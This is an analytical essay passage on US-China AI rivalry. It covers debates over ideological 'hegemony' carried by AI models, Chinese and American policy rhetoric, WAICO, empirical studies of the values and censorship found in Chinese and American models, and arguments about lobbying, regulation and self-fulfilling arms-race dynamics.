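Beijing also has limited power over models that have already been released. It can make a company in Hangzhou withdraw a model from its website, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people around the world have downloaded. To control what people do with future models, it would have to stop companies from publishing them, and would then lose many of the foreign developers it wants to attract.

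## The argument that AI models carry a country's ideas abroad

When a student in Jakarta asks an AI model why some countries are poor, the answer draws on particular ideas about markets, governments and history. The student may not notice these ideas or know where they came from. Some Chinese scholars worry that the ideas are Western even when the model is Chinese. Many people in Washington expect American models to spread American values and fear that cheap Chinese models will spread the Chinese Communist Party's.

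### Hegemony and discourse power

Both arguments resemble one that Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist, made after Mussolini's government imprisoned him in 1926. Gramsci asked why workers in Western Europe had not followed Russia's into revolution. He concluded that a ruling class governs by consent as well as force. Schools, churches and newspapers spread its view of the world until most people take it for common sense and accept arrangements that mainly benefit the ruling class. Gramsci called this hegemony. Between countries, it means dominance that depends partly on other countries accepting the leader's ideas as natural or universal. Strange's structural power is broader, because it also covers rules that people obey but resent.

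Chinese officials use "hegemony" differently. Their usual word, *baquan*, means domination by a stronger country, which need not involve persuasion. They have accused both the Soviet Union and the United States of "hegemonism".

*Huayuquan*, or discourse power, is the ability to set the terms in which others discuss a matter. *Quan* can mean either "power" or "right", so the word also hints at a right to speak that others have denied. If diplomats start discussing chip exports as a question of fair access to technology instead of military security, China has gained discourse power, even if no government has changed its policy yet. Discourse power becomes hegemony in Gramsci's sense when people no longer notice that anyone chose the terms.

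### Zheng Yongnian on Western ideas in Chinese models

The political scientist Zheng Yongnian told the South China Morning Post in September 2025 that China needed its own social science before it could have its own AI. Zheng heads an institute of international affairs at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus. Sinification's *Sinicising AI* reprints the interview.

Zheng starts from the claim that the humanities and social sciences determine what a technology means for a society. Engineers can build a program that ranks job applicants, for example, but they need ideas about merit and fairness to decide which qualities should raise an applicant's rank.

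Zheng then argues that the social science taught in China is Western. European and American scholars built their theories by generalising from their own societies, and he thinks these theories have failed to explain Confucian, Islamic and Indian societies. One of his examples is "civil society", a term for the associations that people form outside the state. Zheng says the term implies opposition to the state, whereas in China society and state have no sharp boundary between them. He prefers the term "active society".

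AI models learn from what people feed them, and even Chinese scientists publish their best work in English. Zheng therefore expects AI to make thought converge on Western ideas. He calls DeepSeek a success but says the way it produces knowledge is "no different" from ChatGPT's. A Chinese scholar who relies on either model to build a theory of China risks what Zheng calls colonisation.

His remedy is to prepare Chinese material for the AI models, drawn from the country's long historical record and from four decades of economic reform. But he doesn't think material is enough. He complains that when Chinese scholars tell a Chinese story now, they still use Western theory and take only the evidence from China. He wants them to keep Western methods and develop their own concepts, as the anthropologist Fei Xiaotong did in *Peasant Life in China*. His other examples include Mao, who started a revolution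 in the countryside when, according to European theory, he should have started in the cities.

To see how convergence could happen, suppose that 60 percent of the texts on some question give a Western explanation and 40 percent give a Chinese one. A model that always gives the most common explanation will give the Western one every time. If people write a third of all new texts with this model, and the other authors keep to the existing mix, the Western share of new texts rises to 73 percent (two-thirds of 60, plus a third of 100). If the other authors then match this new mix, the share rises to 82 percent in the next round. A model that gave each explanation as often as it appears in the texts would leave the shares at 60 and 40, so convergence depends on how the model's answers are selected as well as on its training data.

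The example also shows a problem with Zheng's remedy. This model's answers would stay the same if the Chinese share rose from 40 to 49 percent, but would reverse if it rose to 51 percent. The texts would then converge on the Chinese explanation, which would not restore the variety whose loss Zheng regrets. Real models are less crude, and their answers can change with the language of the question.

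Zheng's argument is weakest where he infers that a theory made in the West must fit China badly. Theories often work far from where they were developed. He also says Chinese scholars accepted Western theories because they found the logic convincing, not because anyone forced them to. A critic could call that ordinary learning and object to the word "colonisation". Gramsci might have answered that hegemony works by convincing people. But if being convincing counts against a theory, there is no way to tell a dominant idea from a correct one. It would be more useful to test which theory predicts better. Someone who thinks in terms of civil society might expect China's growing middle class to organise against the government, while someone who thinks in terms of an active society would expect it to work through the state.

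### Song-Chun Zhu on the story of compute

In January 2025, eight days before DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese scholar, Song-Chun Zhu, saw American influence in the way people talk about AI. Zhu is dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government. In *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), an interview for a state-run financial news site, he describes the contest as above all a struggle for confidence and control of the narrative.

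Zhu argues that an American story presents data, compute and chips as barriers no other country can overcome. In Zhu's account, this story makes people and companies elsewhere lose confidence, invest cautiously and innovate more slowly. International capital goes to the United States instead, where it pays for research and widens the gap, making the story easier to believe. This is closer to Gramsci's hegemony than anything in Zheng's interview, because the rivals hold themselves back.

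Zhu wants China to reshape "global discourse power" by creating world-class technology "through Chinese thought". He recommends "small data, big tasks", an approach in which an AI system uses its own values and limited information to work out what needs doing. He has introduced a test for such systems, modelled on tests of infant development. He also blames imitation for China's "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, when companies rushed out similar products and, in his view, wasted a great deal of money.

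Events soon supported part of Zhu's argument. R1 made the American story harder to believe, and investors rushed to sell Nvidia's shares, so confidence does affect investment. But DeepSeek had succeeded with a large language model, not with small data. The link between compute and loss is also an experimental result that doesn't depend on what investors believe. Zhu has an interest too, since he recommends his own research as the alternative. His argument is most convincing about money, because the belief that only American companies can afford to scale helps those companies raise the funds to do it.

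### The autonomous knowledge system

Both scholars were taking up an official theme. In a speech at Renmin University in April 2022, Xi Jinping said that developing philosophy and social science with Chinese characteristics came down to building "China's autonomous knowledge system". In *Institutions Outpace Ideas in 'Autonomous Knowledge System'*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Mittelstaedt (2026) cites two Chinese scholars who define this system as an understanding of the laws governing human society that grows out of China's own history and practice. Xi issued a new directive on the subject in 2026, according to Han (2026) in *The Philosophical Logic of Building China's Autonomous Knowledge System*.

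The label has even been applied to police dogs. In December 2025 the Ministry of Public Security argued, in the name of "independent control", that police should favour domestic dogs such as the Kunming dog over German Shepherds and Rottweilers. The Kunming dog itself comes from a 1950s breeding programme that crossed local dogs with German Shepherds.

Marxism raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the Party's philosophy came from Germany. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University answers that Marxism found a "civilizational carrier" in China. But if Chinese practice can make a German theory Chinese, it could presumably do the same for an American one. The origin of an idea would then matter less than how people use it.

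Mittelstaedt's main criticism is that the Party can order the creation of disciplines, colleges and textbooks, but not of original ideas. By May 2026 the Ministry of Education had approved special research projects in all 29 main disciplines of philosophy and social science, at more than 100 universities. Its draft list of new textbooks had 3,404 titles. New concepts are scarcer, and Xu Yong, a political scientist at Central China Normal University, warns that homegrown ones may remain "concept orphans", with nothing to connect them. Cheng Meidong of Peking University fears that scholars will all rush to join the effort at once, as in a political campaign.

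Most of the decline in Party history programmes that Mittelstaedt cites came before the government made the subject a top-level discipline in September 2022, so it isn't evidence that the reform failed. A 2023 survey found that the number of institutions offering a master's degree in the subject had fallen from 96 to 71 over about a decade. Only 11 doctoral programmes admitted anyone in 2021. By the end of 2024, the new discipline had 14 doctoral programmes.

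Yan Xuetong, one of China's best-known scholars of international relations, criticises the project. In *An autonomous knowledge system needs more than Chinese characteristics* (Yan, 2026), he argues that Chinese discussion has focused on "autonomous" and neglected "knowledge" and "system". He quotes Baidu's online encyclopedia, which defines the system as rooted in traditional culture, based on Chinese practice and suited to guiding Chinese modernisation. Yan notes that Chinese research on nuclear weapons, AI or African history does not meet this definition.

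Yan thinks a body of knowledge becomes independent when its authors answer specific questions that others can check. China's nuclear scientists succeeded because they mastered scientific methods, and he wants his own field to do the same. A system then forms when scholars criticise one another's assumptions and evidence, but he finds that Chinese specialists in international relations engage more with foreign work than with each other's. He adds that scholars need the right to choose what they study and how, which is awkward for the official project because bodies within the Party's propaganda system supervise it. Yan also points out that Chinese commentators routinely use geopolitics, which began in Europe, to explain world affairs without noticing its contradictions.

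Other scholars stay closer to the official view. Ren, in *A Chinese Theory of International Relations, on China's Own Terms*, wants Chinese scholars to engage with foreign work but judge their own "with ourselves as the principal point of reference". He would stop treating publication in English-language journals as the main sign of quality. This could free researchers from foreign fashions, but it could also remove a check on bad work, especially where the people who approve a discipline have a stake in it. Mittelstaedt gives the example of a Renmin professor who proposed making Party history a top-level discipline and then sat on the group that reviews it.

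Zheng says many Chinese universities claim to have already built an independent knowledge system but are "talking to themselves". He complains that some economics books just replace "Western" in the title with "Chinese". He says ideas have influence abroad only if people there read, understand and accept them and pass them on, and he thinks China has problems at every stage.

Officials are more hopeful about what AI can do for the project. In May 2026 Renmin University's Party secretary, Zhang Donggang, wrote that AI could provide "entirely new energy" for it, while philosophy and social science kept AI on the right course. Zhang (2026), in *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to suggest research topics and help judge how original a piece of work is, though he warns that scholars could come to depend on algorithms. But if Zheng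 is right about what the models have learned, using them this way would give Western ideas more influence over Chinese scholarship.

### American hopes and fears about values

American politicians make much the same assumption about what models carry. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator from Arizona, warned that China would program AI with Chinese values, and wanted to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank Third Way during Biden's presidency, argued that each country's values are embedded in its AI policies and the underlying technology. It listed free speech, privacy and the rule of law as American values, and obedience, social harmony and state control as Chinese ones. It also suggested that censorship might permanently hold back Chinese innovation, because generative AI seemed better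 suited to an uncensored world. That suggestion looks less plausible now that Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) distinguishes three beliefs that such statements tend to conflate. Bill Drexel is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and wants the United States to compete harder over values.

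The most common belief, which Drexel calls breakaway dominance, is that the leader's values will spread by themselves. On this view, American law, language and institutions would follow American AI around the world, just as British ones spread after Britain industrialised first. Drexel doubts this because it requires a lasting lead, and Chinese laboratories are too close behind. He also argues that "technology neither establishes nor preserves values passively". His example is the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control and China turned into a means of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies.

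People who hold the view Drexel calls encoded values expect a struggle over the values each side deliberately builds into its products. China requires AI services to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel finds no effort as organised in the United States, and thinks some American products, such as tools for faking videos of politicians, weaken democracy. He thinks the more likely danger is that cheap authoritarian AI will outsell slightly better American AI that does little to promote American values.

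He uses the term "emergent control regimes" for rules that rivals gradually accept, such as those on nuclear weapons. Such regimes can also bring prestige. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech made the United States look generous with nuclear technology and pushed the Soviet Union into building costly reactors for other countries.

Drexel recommends a national commission to work out what democratic AI would be for. His concern is oddly similar to Zheng's. Each thinks the other country's ideas are gaining influence and that his own country has not said clearly enough what it believes.

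CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*, by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, relies more on building infrastructure. It proposes that Washington finance data centres, power plants and models abroad, so that "a free society and free market ushers in the AI era". It compares these projects to the Suez Canal, which Britain opposed and then bought into once its trade depended on it. The comparison gives good reason to think that infrastructure brings influence, but little reason to think that it spreads values, since a government can censor its citizens from an American-built data centre as easily as from a Chinese one.

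*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs article that Rhodium Group lists among its publications, makes the largest claim of this kind. It describes the struggle as a competition over "whose vision of the world order will reign supreme". In its account, the United States wants to keep its technological dominance and China wants to close the gap, but neither has a clear idea of what winning would look like. Middle powers want to avoid being overshadowed by either superpower, and technology companies want open markets, so both groups hope AI will lead to a world with several centres of power. Including these aims is a useful correction to Zheng and Sinema, who treat the rest of the world mainly as an audience.

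### "AI hegemonism" and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's government made its own accusation of hegemony during the dispute over distillation. On 27 July 2026, after American officials threatened sanctions on companies such as Moonshot AI, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that the ministry also argued that innovation was nobody's exclusive privilege, and noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. In September the ministry added a charge of "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

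This is *baquan* rather than hegemony in Gramsci's sense, because the ministry was objecting to sanctions and to control over chips and data, and did not mention American ideas passing for common sense. Its September statement described distillation as "mutual learning among AI models" that makes better use of human knowledge. That defence is hard to reconcile with Xi's knowledge project. If Zheng is right, a Chinese company that trains its model on millions of Claude's answers is importing American ideas on a large scale. The Commerce Ministry wants this practice to remain possible, while the education and propaganda authorities are paying scholars to become less dependent on the West.

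China has also tried to influence the rules. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, by the count in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The next day Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South, the world's developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is beneficial, safe and fair AI.

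WAICO is outside the United Nations system (Caixin Global, 2026), but the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the launch. He said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, a view that suited his hosts. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first to approve it, and that WAICO then had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational.

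WAICO is the sort of control regime Drexel has in mind, and China acted first. The most likely benefit for China is discourse power, because members meeting in Shanghai will discuss AI as a matter of development and access. It is uncertain whether others will adopt those terms. Governments can join in the hope of cheap technology and training without changing how they think about AI, and rules that the United States doesn't accept would not apply to most of the world's AI compute.

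### How Chinese and American models answer

Researchers have begun to check what values the models express. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. One has 36 statements about morality, including one that children should learn to be loyal to their country. The other lists 19 actions, including divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, and asks how justifiable each is on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model took each survey 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. In further rounds, the researchers told the model that it was Chinese or American. They then compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people for the statements and more than 5,000 for the actions, roughly half of them from each country.

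They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two respondents rank the items in the same pattern, 0 means the patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the 19 actions, the models' similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. The results imply a gap of about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, so a model's country of origin made little difference. Asking in Chinese or giving the model a Chinese identity didn't narrow the gap much either. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

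Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons. About half the text on the web is in English, some Chinese models may have learned from American ones, and developers everywhere train models to avoid causing harm, which the American respondents also ranked highly. The results for the 36 moral statements are weaker evidence than those for the 19 actions, because the average Chinese answer to the statements was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, although the models leaned further towards the Americans than that. But five models refused some of the questions about the actions, so the researchers had to leave them out of the main comparison.

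This supports Zheng's suspicion that a Chinese model can reflect Western habits of thought. But the surveys cover sex, punishment and loyalty, while Zheng worries about theories of the state and the economy. A closer test would be to ask models why Shenzhen grew rich and have scholars identify the theories in the answers. Chinese models also differ from one another. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen closely matched standard measures of Chinese culture, while DeepSeek departed from them, for example on acceptance of hierarchy.

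The result is better news for Americans than Drexel would expect, since Chinese models came to share Americans' views on divorce without any action by the US government. But it's doubtful that these are "American values", because the study compared only two countries and the models might resemble the Dutch even more. Americans also disagree bitterly about several of these questions. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy what he called "woke" AI, so his administration may not welcome the spread of these values.

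A model's country of origin matters a great deal on questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions to four Chinese models and five others, in 100 separate conversations for each. They took most of the subjects from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events the Chinese government had censored on social media.

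| Model | Origin | Refused to answer, when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five models from OpenAI and Meta | United States | 0–2.8% |

DeepSeek was also completely wrong in about 22 percent of its answers, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

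Pan and Xu, political scientists at Stanford and Princeton, looked for explanations other than censorship. If Chinese training text were the main cause, the models should refuse much less in English, but the language of the question mattered less than where the model came from. If the Chinese models were just worse, they should also do badly on harmless subjects, but the difference between them and the other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The researchers stress that this doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023. They also chose questions likely to provoke censorship, so someone who asks about cooking or physics would meet far fewer refusals, though perhaps still some. DeepSeek, for example, refused to give travel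 advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao.

A model that won't discuss Liu Xiaobo withholds information but offers no Chinese idea in its place, which is far from hegemony in Gramsci's sense. A slanted answer could come closer. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a study by researchers at Taiwan AI Labs, compared DeepSeek R1 with an OpenAI model on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news. It found that R1's answers were most biased in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, less so in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and hardly at all in English. The bias also appeared in answers about culture and lifestyle. These findings differ from Pan and Xu's, perhaps because Pan and Xu counted refusals and errors while the Taiwanese researchers looked for propaganda.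 If both studies are right, a user in Nairobi who writes in English will sometimes get no answer about Chinese politics but will seldom get Beijing's version of it.

Surveys and pointed questions may also miss what models do in ordinary use. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, therefore asked 19 models simply to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. Western models described people known for supporting human rights, equality and minorities more favourably. Models writing in Chinese described supporters of the People's Republic more favourably and its critics less so. American models also differed significantly from one another over progressive values, and Chinese models made for the home market differed from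 those made for international use. Buyl and colleagues cite Gramsci among the philosophers who doubted that anyone could be ideologically neutral, and decline to say which models are biased.

These studies measured what models write, and none of them tested whether readers change their minds. Pan and Xu expect the effect to vary. Someone who already knows about censorship may ask a forbidden question to see what happens, while someone looking for basic facts may never learn that anything is missing. That person may not know the model is Chinese, because companies abroad build their own products on it. Those companies can also change the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on subjects that Beijing censors, and published the new version as R1 1776.

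## Who uses these descriptions and what they change

Researchers now study the words people use about the contest. Within days of R1's release in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated the model as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead.

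*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) quotes both reactions. The paper compares four sets of texts about DeepSeek from the months after the release: US government documents, articles on Xinhua's website Xinhuanet, and discussions on the American forum Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Sovereignty, scale and openness were themes throughout the texts. Each theme linked a political story to something physical, either a chip, a data centre or a file of model weights.

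### One chip and four descriptions

DeepSeek had trained on the H800, Nvidia's reduced chip for the Chinese market. The four groups described this chip very differently.

| Texts | What they made of the chip | What they concluded from DeepSeek's success |
|---|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks | Washington needs stricter controls |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed | Sanctions only make Chinese companies innovate |
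| Reddit | A reason to buy or sell Nvidia's shares | Efficient models may reduce demand for chips |
| Zhihu | A tie to Nvidia's software | DeepSeek did well but still depends on Nvidia |

A US House of Representatives committee on China accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet wrote that Washington was trying to strangle China's industrial development. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that its models still ran on CUDA, the software people use to program Nvidia's chips.

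All four descriptions could be true at once. Chips can leak through Singapore while DeepSeek does well with legal ones, remains tied to CUDA and frightens Nvidia's shareholders. The comparison illustrates framing in Entman's sense well, because each group picked out the fact that mattered for its own purposes. Liu and Widder's evidence doesn't establish their further conclusion that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". How far one country's models trail the other's is a factual question, however people talk about chips. Reddit and Zhihu attract people unusually interested in technology, so they are a poor guide to what most Americans or Chinese people think.

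The study's main idea is a loop in which people claim there is a race, and governments and investors respond by paying for data centres, restricting exports and setting up new institutions. Others then cite these measures as proof of the race and ask for more. Liu and Widder call this "discursive-material articulation". They take part of the idea from Paul Edwards, a historian who described Cold War computers as both machines and metaphors. Military ambitions shaped the computers, and the computers made total surveillance and control of the world seem achievable.

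Export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did well with it, and officials used the result to argue for more controls. If DeepSeek had done badly, the same officials could have said the controls were working. Xinhuanet's argument that China should stop relying on American chips has the same weakness, since a Chinese failure would also have supported it.

This reasoning isn't always circular. The first export controls allowed the H800, so its success was a fair reason to think they were too loose. But defenders of the controls would be more convincing if they said in advance what Chinese result would count as a failure of the policy.

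Liu and Widder find a similar loop around data centres. Before R1, investors, electricity planners and the officials behind the export controls all planned on the belief that better AI needs ever more compute. This belief led to funding for data centres, which people then took as evidence that the belief was right. R1 needed a small fraction of the compute that people assumed its American rivals used, yet neither government gave up on scale. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models strengthened the case for producing more energy and building faster. In this case, though, the scaling experiments independently support the belief.

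Both governments presented the free release of AI models as a national achievement. A Xinhuanet article said Chinese companies had gone from benefiting from the open-source community to contributing to it, and had broken through a "technology blockade". In its action plan, the White House said it wanted open models to spread American values.

### What companies say the race requires

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines the role of technology companies in the race and calls them "power brokers". Transformer's investigation of lobbying draws heavily on the paper, and one of the co-authors edits Transformer.

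The earliest example in the investigation dates from 2017. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Since then, companies have used the race to argue for various policies.

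| Who | What they said competition with China required | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition | Fewer restrictions |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Pentagon contracts |
| Anthropic | Stricter export controls on chips | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls on chips | Sales in China |
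| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | Compute, customers and training data |

OpenAI's proposals for Trump's action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

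Some of these companies won large contracts. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But this doesn't show that the companies won the contracts by talking about China. AI also improved a great deal in those years, and the war in Ukraine gave armies reason to buy more software and drones.

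Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite policies, and both appeal to the race. At an event in September 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to get American technology used around the world. People can use the race to defend both selling chips and withholding them, so the word alone doesn't determine the policy. The speakers disagree because of what each thinks winning means, and perhaps because of what each company sells.

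Many of the people involved sincerely believe in the danger. Some of the officials behind Biden's chip controls came from research on catastrophic risks, not from the AI business. Jason Matheny, for example, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo recounts that in 2021 and 2022 officials worried first about anyone misusing advanced AI, then increasingly about China. They came to fear that China would gain unspecified strategic advantages if it reached AGI first, and the export controls followed in October 2022.

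People can also profit from a description they believe. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. These investments are consistent with believing his own forecast, but they also give him a reason to want others to believe it.

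Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded work at CSET and RAND. Transformer's investigation lists both research institutes among those that seem to have shaped Biden's thinking. Transformer discloses the connection, and the investigation criticises a position that the funder helped to promote.

### An argument against regulation

People who oppose regulation often say that rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and defines it as the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than regulation could by reducing risk. Companies and officials in both countries have used this argument, though most of the well-known examples are American. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025,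 Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, traces how such arguments spread. Witnesses from industry connected light regulation with American values and warned senators about China as a rival. Several senators then took up the theme. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, was concerned that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and wanted American AI to strengthen "open markets, open societies, and democracy". China also served as an example of bad regulation, with a warning against copying its "state-driven approach". The argument was therefore that rules would both help China win and make America more like China. The order in which people spoke suggests that industry influenced the senators, but many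 senators were already wary of China.

The argument that regulating AI helps China has had mixed success. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned, on a website it paid for, that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said that the United States could otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That vote shows that Samm Sacks of the think tank New America exaggerated when she described to Transformer an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it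 done".

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman started Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

Abiri asks whether deregulation would make a country safer, even assuming the AI contest is a race. It could do so only if a lead lasts, regulation slows development considerably, and the extra speed adds more security than the missing safeguards would have.

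Abiri questions whether a lead lasts, reporting that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. These percentages seem to be based on popularity scores, which are a poor measure of ability. Better estimates put the lead at three to seven months, which is still short enough to support Abiri's point.

Abiri argues that rules need not hold an industry back, because environmental standards helped create Tesla and China's BYD instead of killing the car industry. Companies also report that clear rules reduce uncertainty about their potential liability. The comparison with cars is only partly useful, because those standards required companies to make a particular kind of product, and some became good at making it. A rule that requires safety tests before release has a different effect.

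How much regulation reduces a country's lead depends on what it slows. If a country is six months ahead and testing delays each release by a month without affecting research, its lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If the rules slow research itself by a tenth, the country loses 1.2 months every year and its whole lead in five years. The loss would be smaller if the follower depended on copying the leader, because a slower leader would give it less to copy. Even someone who thinks the race is decisive could therefore accept the testing rule and oppose the one that slows research, but opponents of regulation usually talk as if all rules slowed research.

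Abiri thinks the lack of safeguards would soon do harm. In the near term he worries about cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda, later about AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually about AGI that nobody controls. A defender of deregulation could reply that American rules don't bind Chinese companies. If a Chinese open-weight model could help someone make a weapon, a California law would not prevent that. This is a serious objection to relying on national rules alone, and a reason to negotiate with China. It is a weaker objection to rules against accidents in American laboratories, because American regulators could prevent those accidents whatever China did.

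### Whether interested speakers are wrong

Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves companies that want freedom and politicians who want simple stories. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, writes that many prominent promoters of the race "stand to benefit from it directly". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, but accepts that some speakers probably believe what they say.

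But someone who profits from a claim can still be right, and even an exaggerated danger can be real. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had very few and that the United States was ahead. But the Soviet Union was a dangerous rival, and it built a huge missile force in the following decade.

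It is sensible to give such testimony little weight and look for better evidence. OpenAI would probably warn about China whether or not China was racing, so its warnings are weak evidence of a race. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Lisa Su, for example, told the Axios event that AMD's most advanced chips "should be export controlled", although AMD would make more money if they weren't. She may have been trying to please the government, but her remark is still better support for some form of control than a similar one from a company that competes with Chinese laboratories.

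Critics' claims also have to rest on evidence about what China does. Researchers who want governments to cooperate on AI safety have a reason to play down Chinese ambitions, and Chinese officials have a reason to call the controls useless.

### How a description could make itself true

Several critics warn that a false belief in a race could start a real one. The process would go roughly like this:

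1. American companies and officials say that China is racing to AGI.
2. Washington restricts China's access to chips, spends more on AI and announces that it wants dominance.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to hold their country down. They spend more on chips and AI, and become more secretive.
4. Americans see the spending and the secrecy, take them as proof of the original claim, and start again.

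This is related to the two-player example, in which a country that expects its rival to race may race too, but it adds money and time. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson studied arms races in a similar way in the first half of the twentieth century. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China has started a secret AGI programme, so the United States spends an extra $12 billion. Each country then answers any increase by the other with half as much. China adds $6 billion, the United States adds $3 billion, China adds $1.5 billion, and so on. The American total is

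12 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 16

or $16 billion, and China's is half of that, $8 billion. China would have spent none of this without the false alarm, but an official who saw the $8 billion might think the alarm had been justified. If each country answered with 90 percent instead of half, the same mistake would lead to about $63 billion of American spending and $57 billion of Chinese spending. If each matched every increase in full, spending would grow until somebody ran out of money.

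So how far the prophecy comes true depends on how strongly each country reacts to the other. Showing that this is happening would require evidence that China did something it would not have done without American words or actions.

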